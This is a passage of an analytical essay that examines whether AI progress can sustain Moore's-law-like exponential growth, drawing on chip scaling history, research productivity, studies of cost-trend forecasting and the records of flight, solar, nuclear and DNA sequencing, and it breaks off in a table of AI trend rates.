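where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), V the voltage and f the number of switches per second. C falls by a factor of k, V² falls by k², and f rises by k, so each transistor uses 1/k² as much power. With k² as many transistors, the power per square millimetre stays the same. If k is 1.4, a chip has twice as many transistors, runs 40% faster and gets no hotter.

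Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. It ended around 2004, when they could no longer lower the voltage as they shrank transistors, because transistors leak too much current at very low voltages. They could still fit more transistors onto a chip, but running them faster now made the chip too hot. Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, has been roughly flat since.

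Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. This helps with work that can be split into parts that run at the same time, but it does much less for tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and measured the two kinds of work separately. They used standard tests of how quickly a processor finishes one task and how many tasks it completes in a given time. Single-task performance slowed after about 2005. The number of tasks completed kept rising at roughly the old rate until about 2015. They also matched the results to chip prices, and added prices for graphics processors (GPUs), which contain a great many simple cores and do most of the calculations in AI. Their rates imply these halving times for cost:

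| Years for the cost to halve | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors, one task | 2.7 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Ordinary processors, many tasks | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Graphics processors | No data | 2.1 | 3.7 |

The two rows for ordinary processors cover whole-number arithmetic. The last single-task figure is so uncertain that it is consistent with no improvement. For arithmetic with decimal fractions, the cost of single-task speed rose after 2015, perhaps because demand from AI and scientific computing raised the price of suitable chips. The tests mostly cover high-end servers, so phones and home computers may have followed a different path.

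The working paper places the slowdown in the mid-2010s, and the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), places it in 2010. But the cost of ordinary processors was already falling much more slowly after 2005. How fast the combined cost of computing fell after 2015 depends heavily on the weight given to graphics processors. It halved about every 16 years if they made up 5% of computing by 2022, and about every 3.6 years if they made up half.

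When shrinking transistors stopped increasing speed, computing power per dollar kept growing for users who could switch to parallel chips. This only partly supports the idea that a new paradigm takes over when an old one stalls, because ordinary programs that run one step at a time began improving much more slowly and have not regained their old pace. AI gained the most because training a neural network consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which many cores can do at once.

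### Chip progress by 2026

Transistors are still getting smaller, but more slowly. The physicist Richard Jones, in *Moore's Law, past and future*, tracks the smallest area that a transistor can occupy, calculated from the spacing of its parts and wires. From 1994 to 2002 density on this measure doubled every 2.2 years. Progress eased slightly up to 2009, and then a new design with the transistor standing up like a fin kept the trend going for about another decade. Since 2020 it has slowed markedly, and the "2 nanometre" generation that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC introduced in 2025 confirmed the slowdown. (The name is now only marketing and doesn't refer to the size of any part.)

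Cost per transistor appears to have stopped improving earlier. Asterisk magazine's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* (2023) cites estimates from one consultancy, International Business Strategies, in which the cost stopped falling in 2011 and then rose to a level last seen around 2005. If these estimates are right, Moore's original economic reason for adding transistors, that each would cost less, stopped applying around 2011, even though the number on a leading chip kept doubling about every two years until at least 2021.

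AI chips have continued to improve much faster than this would suggest. By Epoch AI's figures, their performance per dollar has doubled about every 1.7 years on average since 2016. Smaller transistors account for only part of the gain. For the H100, an Nvidia chip made with TSMC's "5 nanometre" process, Jones attributes much of the improvement to more efficient ways of representing numbers and doing the arithmetic that AI needs. Mounting processors and memory close together in one package also helps.

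Gains of this kind may run out sooner. A chip that stores each number with fewer digits can do more calculations per second, but designers can remove only so many digits. Jones suspects that specialised designs will have diminishing returns for this sort of reason, whereas shrinking transistors repeatedly gave similar percentage gains for decades.

A chip's peak speed also overstates the speed users get when data can't reach the chip fast enough. Asterisk reports that processors' peak speed rose about 90,000-fold over 20 years, while the rate at which standard memory can deliver data rose only 30-fold. The first figure implies a doubling every 1.2 years and the second a doubling every four. Even efficient AI training runs spent about 40% of their time moving data to and from memory.

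### Was Kurzweil right about 2019 and the sixth paradigm?

In 2001, Kurzweil forecast that Moore's law would end by 2019, which was a respectable prediction to make that far ahead. It was good if the law refers to transistor density, whose growth slowed markedly from about 2020. It was somewhat early for transistors per chip and about eight years late for cost per transistor.

His forecast of accelerating growth did much worse. Even for AI chips, the most favourable case, performance per dollar rose only about 37-fold from Nvidia's P100 in 2016 to its GB300 in 2025. His formula implies a gain of about 770-fold over the same years, with the doubling time falling below one year. AI chips' performance per dollar kept growing exponentially, but the growth rate did not rise as his law requires.

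The three-dimensional circuits Kurzweil expected have arrived in part. Makers of memory chips have stacked layers for more than a decade, and two-layer processors, which can raise transistor density by 40%, appeared in 2021. Under the industry's 2023 roadmap, manufacturers would stack transistors in pairs by 2031, roughly doubling density, and then add whole tiers of circuits as transistors stop shrinking. If that works, Kurzweil will have been right about the direction but wrong about the timing by a decade or more. Heat could limit stacking, as it limited clock speeds, because the middle layers are hard to cool. According to Asterisk in 2023, even going beyond 12 layers might be infeasible for the fast memory used with AI chips.

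Most of the improvement since the mid-2000s has come from parallel and specialised chips, which are still made of silicon transistors. If a change in chip design counts as a new paradigm, the sixth has already arrived. But Kurzweil's list defines the fifth paradigm as the integrated circuit, so by that list computing in 2026 is still in the fifth.

The other candidates are far from replacing silicon. IBM researchers have built an optical switch that works 1,000 times faster than a transistor, for instance, but the channels that carry the light have to be hundreds of nanometres wide, so designers can't pack them nearly as densely as transistors. Much more efficient chips are physically possible, since today's use several orders of magnitude more energy per operation than the theoretical minimum. Jones suggests that silicon's success may have crowded out other approaches before they could mature.

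## What caused the long exponential in computing, and does AI share the causes?

Computing improved enormously for decades, though the pace varied. The argument's second premise is that a general cause produced the successive paradigms. The proposed causes are the physics of small transistors, coordination between companies, growing research effort, technologies borrowed from other industries, and pressure to replace a method that is nearing its limits. A cause that only kept silicon chips improving would not explain why a new paradigm follows when one ends, so the premise needs at least one cause that also produces successors.

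### Shrinking improved several things at once

From the 1960s until about 2004, engineers who made a transistor smaller also made it cheaper, faster and less power-hungry. Most engineering involves more trade-offs. A lighter bridge is usually weaker, and a faster car usually burns more fuel. Specialists in optics, chemistry and circuit design could all work on a single quantity, the width of the smallest feature they could print on a chip. They also started far from any physical limit. The features on Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, were about 10 micrometres wide, or tens of thousands of silicon atoms.

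Training compute is the nearest equivalent in AI to feature width. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, ten times as much training compute improves performance by a predictable amount on tasks as different as understanding language, recognising images and writing code. This has held while models grew about a million-fold. So AI developers can also improve many abilities at once by increasing one quantity.

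The economics are different, though. A smaller transistor cost less than the one it replaced, so the improvement helped to pay for itself, whereas a larger training run costs more than the last one. Algorithmic efficiency does make AI cheaper, but researchers have no single quantity to improve. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, attributes the gains largely to many small changes that add up.

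Physics explains well why the silicon era lasted so long, but it doesn't explain the changes of paradigm. Kurzweil (2006) recounts that computer makers shrank vacuum tubes too, until they could shrink them no further. The transistor, which replaced vacuum tubes, came from a different line of research.

### A target for the whole industry

A chip factory depends on printing machines, chemicals and measuring instruments that many other companies take years to develop. A shared timetable keeps these suppliers from finishing early, when they would have no customers, or late, when they would hold up everyone else.

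In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), the historian Christophe Lécuyer argues that Moore deliberately used his law to drive innovation, sell chips and beat rival companies. Intel could keep to the law only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment in time, so Moore and his closest associates promoted it heavily across the industry. They also established national and later international roadmaps, which set the direction and pace of chip development for everyone. In Lécuyer's account, this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

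Moore himself called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep to the predicted pace (quoted in Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the think tank RAND). Mollick (2006) describes how companies turned predictions based on the law into production goals, which in turn strengthened the law's standing as a measure of progress.

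Coordination better explains why progress was regular than why it was possible. A target can get companies to make the advances that physics allows in step with each other, but it can't do much more. Moore's 1975 forecast that yearly doubling would last until about 1980 failed almost at once, and decades of roadmaps did not prevent the slowdown in density after 2020. Some of the progress also came before the coordination. The industry drew up its formal roadmaps in the 1990s, about 30 years after Moore's first paper, and transistors replaced vacuum tubes around 1960, before Moore's law existed.

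AI has a looser version of this cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many developers and investors use scaling laws to guide large investments. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development. But the AI industry has no public roadmap that sets out what each supplier should deliver and when.

AI's targets are also easier to hit without real progress. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) applies Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it, to the metrics behind scaling laws. Doubling a chip's transistor count requires actually adding the transistors, whatever they are worth to the buyer, but a model can score well on a test partly because its training data contained the questions. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option 57%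 of the time on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test.

### Ever more researchers

Research on chips also grew enormously. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two terms:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research and development spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. It finds that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Since chip density kept growing at the roughly constant rate of Moore's law, research productivity must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its old level.

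The number of researchers grew 18-fold over about 45 years, doubling roughly every 11 years. Chip density doubled about 22 times in the same period, so each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before.

If the number of researchers stopped growing, and the difficulty of each doubling depends on how dense chips already are, each doubling would take longer than the last. If the next one took two years, the one after it would take 2.3 years, the sixth 3.9 years and the eleventh 7.4 years. The first ten would take about 39 years instead of 20, so density would still rise, but no longer exponentially.

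An 18-fold increase in researchers only kept the growth rate of chip density from falling. This fits poorly with Kurzweil's model, in which growing resources raise the growth rate itself.

Some economists dispute how to read these figures. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the paper objects to treating exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds vastly more density than the first did. The post argues that it is unsurprising for this to take, by its figure, about 25 times as many researchers. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it doesn't matter for forecasting, because the exponential still needed a growing workforce. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists other objections to the general claim that research productivity is falling, including that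 ideas are getting cheaper to produce and that the measurements are flawed. Some of the spending on chip research went to goals other than density, such as new product designs, so the 18-fold figure may overstate the fall in productivity.

Effort in AI has grown much faster than it did in chipmaking. Genewein and colleagues put growth in computing hardware investment at roughly 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. At that rate, spending rises 18-fold in just over three years. The comparison is rough, because it sets hardware spending against research staff. But another decade at that rate would multiply spending almost 10,000-fold, and AI companies can't keep this up for nearly as long as chipmakers kept hiring. If AI progress also needs ever more effort, the money could run out much sooner, unless AI systems take over a large part of the research.

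### Technologies borrowed from other industries

Kurzweil notes that when computer makers needed something better than vacuum tubes, transistors already had a niche in radio. Computer makers had earlier taken vacuum tubes from radio and telephone equipment, and relays from telephone exchanges.

Niches matter because a new technology usually starts out worse than a mature one at the main job. It needs customers who want something else, such as small size or low power use, and who will pay for its early improvement. By the time the older technology stops improving, the new one has had years of development. Graphics processors came to be used for AI in this way, after video game players had paid for their development.

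This cause can bring in a new paradigm, but only if another industry happens to have developed a suitable component by the time computing needs it. Kurzweil's feedback loops don't guarantee that.

AI's current paradigm has a similar history. Neural networks were for decades a minority approach that most researchers had largely given up on, according to *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026). Their return began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network. So a method can stay out of favour for decades and then become dominant.

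It may be harder for the next AI paradigm to survive than it was for the transistor. Radio makers had their own reasons to buy transistors, even if computer builders didn't want them. Alternative AI methods mostly depend on the same universities, companies and investors that support language models. Lu and colleagues studied 7.2 million computer science papers published from 1990 to 2025 and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly researchers spread their attention across keywords. The coefficient is 0 when every keyword gets equal use and close to 1 when a few get nearly all of it. It was flat until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. By 2025 it had risen from 0.26 to 0.33. Over the same eight years, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over 55%.

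### Does a stalled method create its own replacement?

Kurzweil's own explanation is more ambitious. He wrote in 2006 that the end of a paradigm creates "research pressure" to find the next one. As a current example, he said that people had been discussing the end of Moore's law for some time and that research on three-dimensional molecular computing had increased as a result.

As the gains from an old method shrink, the next dollar of research does more good elsewhere, so researchers and investors have a reason to move. But that incentive doesn't guarantee that they will find a successor. Bell Labs built the first transistor in 1947, only about two years after engineers completed ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. Computer makers had hardly begun to exhaust vacuum tubes, so pressure from them can explain why they later adopted the transistor but not why it existed. Bell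 Labs wanted something better than tubes for the telephone network, so the pressure to invent it came from another industry.

Kurzweil's version of the claim is hard to disprove, because a defender can describe any stall as a wait for the next paradigm and count almost any later improvement as its arrival. A fair test requires someone to say beforehand which measure should recover, how soon, and to what growth rate. A stall that lasted for decades despite high demand and research spending would then count against the claim.

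Single-task processor speed comes close, because chipmakers had a strong incentive to restore its old rate of improvement and still haven't, about two decades after it slowed. Kurzweil could reply that chipmakers responded to the pressure by building parallel chips instead, but he would then be conceding that pressure doesn't produce a successor for every measure people care about. Molecular computing has not replaced silicon either, 20 years after he pointed to the research on it.

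Lu and colleagues argue that a very successful AI paradigm may draw in so many researchers that it uses up the variety of ideas from which its successor would have come. They counted a noun in paper abstracts as a live idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that standard. After both AlexNet and the Transformer, the number of live ideas rose towards a higher ceiling and then fell below it, modestly the first time and severely the second.

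This evidence is suggestive at best. Counting nouns is a crude way to measure ideas, and a shrinking vocabulary could just mean that researchers have settled on standard terms. Published papers also leave out the work that AI companies keep private, and Lu and colleagues accept that the data since 2022 are too thin for a firm conclusion about language models. They also found that, of about 919,000 moves researchers made between subfields, 54% were into AI. This points the other way, because people who move so readily towards a method that works could also leave one that has stalled, if they had somewhere promising to go.

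### How well the causes carry over

The table sets out whether each cause could bring in a new paradigm and what AI has in its place.

| Cause in computing | Could it bring in a new paradigm? | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking transistors | No, it prolonged an existing one | More training compute, but at rising cost |
| Roadmaps | Only by scheduling a successor that engineers already know of | Investment based on scaling laws, without a shared timetable |
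| More research effort | Yes, by paying for alternatives | Much faster growth, which can't last as long |
| Technologies from other industries | Yes, if a suitable one exists | Neural networks were once a niche, but today's alternatives mostly share the same funders |
| Pressure from exhaustion | It can speed adoption, but invention is less certain | Strong incentives, with attention concentrated on one approach |

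So the second premise holds only in a weaker form than the argument needs. Computing moved through successive paradigms partly because a rich and growing industry kept looking for better components and could afford to develop the ones it found. But the money didn't guarantee that a good component would exist. AI has the same money and motive, which makes a successor paradigm more likely than it would be in a poor or neglected field. We can't tell from the history of chips whether a good one exists, because that depends on the findings of AI research.

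### Can a trend made by people be inevitable?

Most of these causes are human decisions, yet writers often describe technological trends as if they ran by themselves. Fisher and Severini criticise this habit in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) and trace much of it to predictions of a "Singularity", a point at which technology advances so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. Kurzweil extended his law back to the Big Bang and called the Singularity humanity's "destiny". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, avoids such cosmic claims, but Fisher and Severini read him as still treating technology as having its own fate.

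In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and derived from it a "Law of Acceleration" for technology, which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would look like "a straight line to infinity". The trend in coal was real, but Adams had no comparable reason to think that whatever drove coal production would drive everything else.

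Fisher and Severini also have the practical worry that a company or government that believes advanced AI is inevitable has a strong reason to get there first. If enough of them race, the prediction may come true largely because they believed it. The chip industry's prophecy was self-fulfilling in the same way, but more is at stake with AI. Fisher and Severini want governments and companies to remember that they have a choice.

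They criticize some of Kurzweil's critics nearly as harshly. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who argues that Kurzweil mistakes the middle of S-curves for exponentials, predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72%, but it has since reached about 92% in the United States. Assuming that every process must follow an S-curve also decides the outcome in advance.

Forecasting may still be possible, because many separate decisions can add up to a steady trend. Moore's two-year doubling lasted for decades even though every company involved could have chosen otherwise. Such a trend is predictable for as long as the incentives behind it last, so a good forecast should name them. For example, *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) argues that the public kept paying for denser chips because other inventions kept turning them into products worth buying, and that without those products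 the investment would have stopped.

In AI, the incentive has already failed once, on a small scale, while the technical trend held. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its improvements were in line with scaling laws. A forecast of AI progress therefore depends not only on which methods work, but also on what customers will pay for, what investors will fund, what governments will allow and what developers choose to do. If companies slowed down, as Amodei urged in September 2026, a successor could be delayed even if it were technically ready.

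## How often do other technologies keep improving when one method reaches its limit?

Testing whether new methods usually replace those that reach their limits requires a sample of many technologies, including some that stalled. In the largest samples, steady trends in cost usually continued for a decade or two, but most of those trends probably ran within a single method. When a method reached its limit, progress sometimes accelerated suddenly, and in one case it has been at a standstill for 50 years.

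### Why computing is a biased example

People cite computing in this argument because it improved for so long. Choosing a case for its outcome is a form of selection bias, and it makes that outcome look more common than it is. Suppose 100 technologies each reach the limits of four methods in turn, and a good successor appears half the time. About six would get a successor on all four occasions, and those six would become famous. Anyone who studied just one of them would see four successes out of four and might conclude that successors always appear.

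One remedy is to choose the technologies to study before their outcomes are known. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* does this by using the breakthrough technologies picked by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*, and judges the magazine's forecasts to be poor. The sample consists of promising new technologies, not methods that had reached their limits, so it doesn't measure how often a successor arrives when a method is exhausted. But a list like this includes the disappointments that histories of successful technologies leave out.

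A wider sample raises a different difficulty, the reference class problem. An estimate of how likely AI is to keep improving depends on which set of past cases, or reference class, it is compared with. AI could be grouped with information technologies, technologies in general or fields of scientific research, and these may have very different records.

The answer also depends on how broadly one defines each technology. Propeller planes had nearly reached their top speed by 1939, but powered flight kept getting faster for almost 40 more years. This looks like a stall if the technology is propeller planes, but like continued progress through a new method if it is powered flight. The argument about AI concerns progress towards a goal by any method, so the fair comparison is with progress towards goals such as faster flight.

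### Do trends in cost persist?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well a simple rule would have forecast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to beer and polyester fibre. They modelled the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost changes by its usual percentage (the drift) plus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so if a shortage makes something 10% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 10%.

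The forecast rule is

cost in τ years = cost today × e^(μτ)

where μ is the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost over the past m years. It is negative when the cost is falling. The expected squared error of the forecast, also in logarithms, is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The τ term comes from new shocks, which accumulate as the years pass. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast but shrinks when there is more past data. With five yearly changes to go on, the typical error is about 3K for a forecast five years ahead and 10K for one twenty years ahead.

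Farmer and Lafond tested the rule on past data. Starting from various dates, they estimated the drift and the size of the shocks from the previous five yearly changes, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks in neighbouring years tend to go the same way, so they cancel out less than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this, which they fitted to the forecast errors.

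Their forecast for solar modules shows how wide the uncertainty is. A watt of capacity cost $0.82 in 2013, and the logarithm of the cost had been falling by 0.10 a year, with a K of 0.15 based on 33 yearly changes. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the rule gives

$0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15

With the correction, the standard deviation of the error is 1.03 in the natural logarithm of price, or a factor of 2.8, so the 95% range runs from about 2 cents to $1.18. Even with a long and fairly steady trend, there is about a 5% chance that modules will cost at least as much in 2030 as they did in 2013.

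Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in their data, where a trend changed. They did not model these separately, but the breaks contribute to the forecast errors they measured. They concluded that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Forecasts improved as the window of past data grew from 4 to 16 years, which supports their conclusion, because old data would mislead if trends changed often. However, there is some evidence that beyond about 11 years costs fell more slowly than the rule predicted, though few of the series are long enough to test this.

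### What the sample leaves out

These results support the view that trends last, but the sample is probably biased towards that view. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 included nuclear power, petrol, crude oil and refined sugar. Dropping them made sense for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster could not have known in advance which ones to leave out. Farmer and Lafond also checked that their results held for random halves of the sample, but they drew those halves from the 53 technologies that remained.

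The sample was also limited to the cost records that could be found. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and most of those series cover less than 20 years. That leaves little time to see a method reach its limit, let alone a successor replace it.

Exponential improvement is common in the sample, but improvement at anything like the pace of Moore's law is rare. The cost of a transistor halved about every 1.4 years. Only five of the 53 technologies had costs that fell by more than about 11% a year. Four were electronic (transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes), and the other was DNA sequencing.

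### Time or production?

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared how well two laws forecast the costs of 62 technologies. The first was a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, and the second was Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law did slightly better, but the two were nearly tied because production tends to grow exponentially.

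The two laws can still lead to different forecasts. If a factory makes the same amount every year, its cumulative production doubles between years 10 and 20, then between years 20 and 40, and again between years 40 and 80. Under Wright's law, costs would fall more and more slowly, while under Moore's law they would fall as fast as before. So if Wright's law describes the real cause, costs keep falling exponentially only as long as production keeps growing exponentially.

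Past data can't easily show which law is right. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested Wright's law on 51 products and again found that the two laws performed similarly. They point out that telling the laws apart would require large swings in production growth, and production usually grows too smoothly. They also cite research in which costs kept falling exponentially even where experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially, which counts against Wright's law as a complete explanation.

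### Do new technologies overtake old ones?

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied methods directly in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), whereas studies of cost track a product more than the methods used to make it. They tested the usual view that a new technology starts out worse than the old one, improves along an S-curve, overtakes it once and stays ahead. Their data covered 14 technologies in four markets: lighting, computer storage, monitors and printers. They counted a technology as new if it worked on different scientific principles, whether or not it later succeeded.

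Contrary to the usual view, most technologies stayed flat for long periods and then improved suddenly, much like the waves in chip density, instead of following a single S-curve. The paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never crossed. Gas-discharge lamps, an example from later work by Sood and Tellis, stagnated for years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, but after almost 20 years they improved substantially and regained the lead. A flat stretch is therefore weak evidence that a method has reached its limit, and progress can resume without a new method replacing the old one.

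*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) extended the data to 25 technologies in six markets, adding car batteries and data transmission. For each technology, it recorded the best product on sale each year, judged on the measure that mattered most to buyers, such as light per watt for lamps. In its model, performance rises in steps separated by waits, which average about 20 years for incandescent bulbs and 15 months for magnetic storage.

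They also tested how well several models predicted the last five years of each record. Extrapolating an exponential gave a median error of 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or 0.30 when the model could also use information such as the number of competing technologies. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.24. Their own step-and-wait model had the smallest errors, 0.20 without the extra information and 0.13 with it.

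Exponential trends worked well for Farmer and Lafond, but "no change" beat an exponential here. The two studies measured different things. A manufacturer can make the same product a little cheaper every year, but the best product on the market improves only when someone launches a better one, which may not happen within five years. AI forecasts could differ in the same way, depending on whether they concern the cost of a given ability or the ability of the best model.

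Only three of these 25 technologies, all of them ways of transmitting data, kept pace with chips by doubling their performance at least every two years on average.

### Flight, electricity, storage and DNA

Four well-documented histories show how differently things can go when the goal stays the same.

| Goal | Established method | Successor | In time? | What mainly decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
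| Faster flight, to 1945 | Propellers | Jets | Yes | Physics |
| Faster flight, since 1976 | Jets | Rocket planes and scramjets, which stayed experimental | No | Probably economics |
| Cheaper low-carbon electricity | Nuclear reactors | Solar modules | Decades late | Economics |
| Denser storage, to 2009 | Magnetic disks | Several rivals, none of which improved as fast | Not needed | Physics and economics |
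| Cheaper DNA sequencing | Reading relatively few fragments at once | Reading millions at once | Yes, early | Physics and economics |

The official airspeed record for planes with piston engines and propellers reached 469 mph in 1939. In 2017 a piston-engined plane flew at 532 mph in a straight line, only 13% faster after 78 years. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, so the method had reached a physical limit. Jets arrived as propeller planes were nearing that limit, and one set a record of 606 mph in 1945.

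Progress then sped up. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until shortly before 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, reached 1,132 mph. From then until 1965 it rose by 129 mph a year. Someone writing in 1965 could have described flight much as Kurzweil described computing, with a new paradigm replacing an exhausted one and progress speeding up. If the record had kept rising by 129 mph a year, it would now be almost 10,000 mph.

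Instead, the speed record has barely moved since. An American spy plane, the SR-71, reached 2,193 mph in 1976, and that record still stood 40 years later, according to FAI's *Eldon Joersz* (2016), a profile of its pilot from the body that certifies aviation records. The plane was close to its limits. David Peters, a former SR-71 pilot, told 19FortyFive that heat sometimes kept it below three times the speed of sound, and that its engine inlets and flight controls would have problems at about 3.55 times.

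But those limits applied to one design. A rocket plane carried a pilot at 4,519 mph in 1967, and in 2004 an uncrewed scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in a supersonic stream of air, reached 6,755 mph. Faster methods existed, but nobody developed them into ordinary aircraft, most likely because too few customers would pay for the extra speed. The US Air Force retired the SR-71 in 1998, after Lockheed had built only 32.

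The land speed record has a similar history. AI Impacts (2019) finds that the record's growth jumped from 1.8 to 164 mph a year around the time jet-powered cars arrived in the 1960s. But the current record, 763 mph, dates from 1997.

Solar and nuclear power came into use at almost the same time. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first used practically on a satellite in 1958. By Farmer and Lafond's figures, the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013 (both in 2013 dollars), a factor of about 2,330. Over a similar period, electricity from new American nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive. For several decades, expert forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

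Splitting an atom releases as much energy as it ever did, so physics can't explain the rise in nuclear costs. Farmer and Lafond note that making plants safer cost money. Another likely reason is that builders of nuclear plants get far fewer chances to learn from experience, because each plant is a huge construction project, while solar modules come off production lines by the million.

Whether nuclear power found a successor depends on the goal. New reactor designs did not reverse the rise in costs. If the goal is cheap low-carbon electricity, solar power is a good successor. The two cost roughly the same by about 2014, ignoring differences such as the need for sunlight and the disposal of nuclear waste, but that was more than half a century after both began. Solar power has not needed a new paradigm, since most modules still use crystalline silicon, as the first practical cells did.

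Hard disks also show how long one method can last. Sood and colleagues estimate that the density of magnetic storage doubled about every 2.2 years on average from 1937 to 2009. Optical storage entered the market in 1982, magneto-optical storage in 1986, and semiconductor and holographic storage in 2002. None improved faster on average than magnetic storage. Buyers wanted more capacity, and for about 30 years disk makers shared the goal of increasing density and borrowed advances from microelectronics. Solid-state drives, which store data on chips, have since replaced disks in most laptops, mainly because they are faster and sturdier.

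DNA sequencing is the best case for Kurzweil's view. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome fell by about 57% a year from 2001 to 2013, or more than 20,000-fold in all. The decline was uneven, with the standard deviation of the yearly changes almost as large as the average change. The steepest falls began around 2008, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. The older method was still getting cheaper at the time, so the switch sped up progress that had not stalled. DNA fragments are tiny, so there was plenty of room to read more of them at once, and researchers had many uses for cheaper genomes.

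### What makes a successor likely?

None of these studies measures how often a successor emerged within, say, ten years of a method reaching its limit, so they don't give a percentage to apply to AI. They do support expecting, by default, that a steady trend will continue for some years, with a range of error that widens quickly. The case for expecting a successor after a method reaches its limit is weaker, because it rests on a handful of histories with different outcomes.

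The histories suggest that one feature to look for is physical room to improve on the goal itself, by any method. Jets helped because the speed of sound limited propellers but not flight itself. Electricity from coal has much less room to improve. Farmer and Lafond note that fuel makes up about 40% of its cost, that the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and that typical plants are about a third efficient. Even doubling that efficiency would only halve the fuel needed, while the cost of solar modules halved about every seven and a half years.

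Continued demand for the same kind of improvement matters just as much. Buyers kept wanting more storage and cheaper DNA sequencing, but most air travellers did not want to pay for ever faster planes.

It also helps if a rival method already has its own customers. Satellites gave solar cells a market when they were far too expensive for ordinary electricity, just as radio had done for the transistor. But having many rivals may not help. Sood and colleagues found that technologies with more competitors improved in smaller steps and after longer waits, perhaps because money and researchers were spread more thinly. This is a correlation across 25 technologies, so it doesn't show that competition caused the slower improvement. They also found that newer technologies tended to improve in larger steps and after shorter waits, which fits Kurzweil's claim that better tools speed up later progress.

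Even a good successor can be slow to take over. Knowledge at Wharton's *what makes emerging technologies click* contrasts inkjet printers, which quickly overtook dot-matrix ones, with high-definition television, which took decades to reach the mainstream. LED lamps went on sale in 1965 but also took decades to become the normal way to light a home. Sood and colleagues estimate that the light they gave per watt grew fast enough to double about every five years, compared with about every 35 years for incandescent bulbs.

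## Which AI trend is being compared with Moore's law?

AI progress has no objective count like the number of transistors on a chip, so whether the argument's third premise holds, that AI resembles computing in the ways that matter, depends on what one measures. People compare Moore's law with the amount of computing that AI companies use, their spending, the efficiency of their algorithms, the price of a given quality of answer, and the ability of AI systems. These trends move at different rates, and some can continue for much longer than others.

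O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, plot several AI trends on one chart beside Moore's law. They report that training compute doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, and that the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people, doubles every seven months. Both are much faster than the two-year doubling in Moore's law. But a company can double its training compute by doubling its budget, whereas doubling the transistors on a chip took an advance in engineering. O'Neill and colleagues also infer from the seven-month doubling that AI becomes more than three times as capable each year, but a model that can do a three-hour task isn't obviously three times as capable as one that can do a one-hour task.

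The table gives recent rates. The last row comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), and the other AI figures come from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Change per year | Time to double (or halve) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a leading chip | 1.4× | 2 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.5× | 1.7 years |
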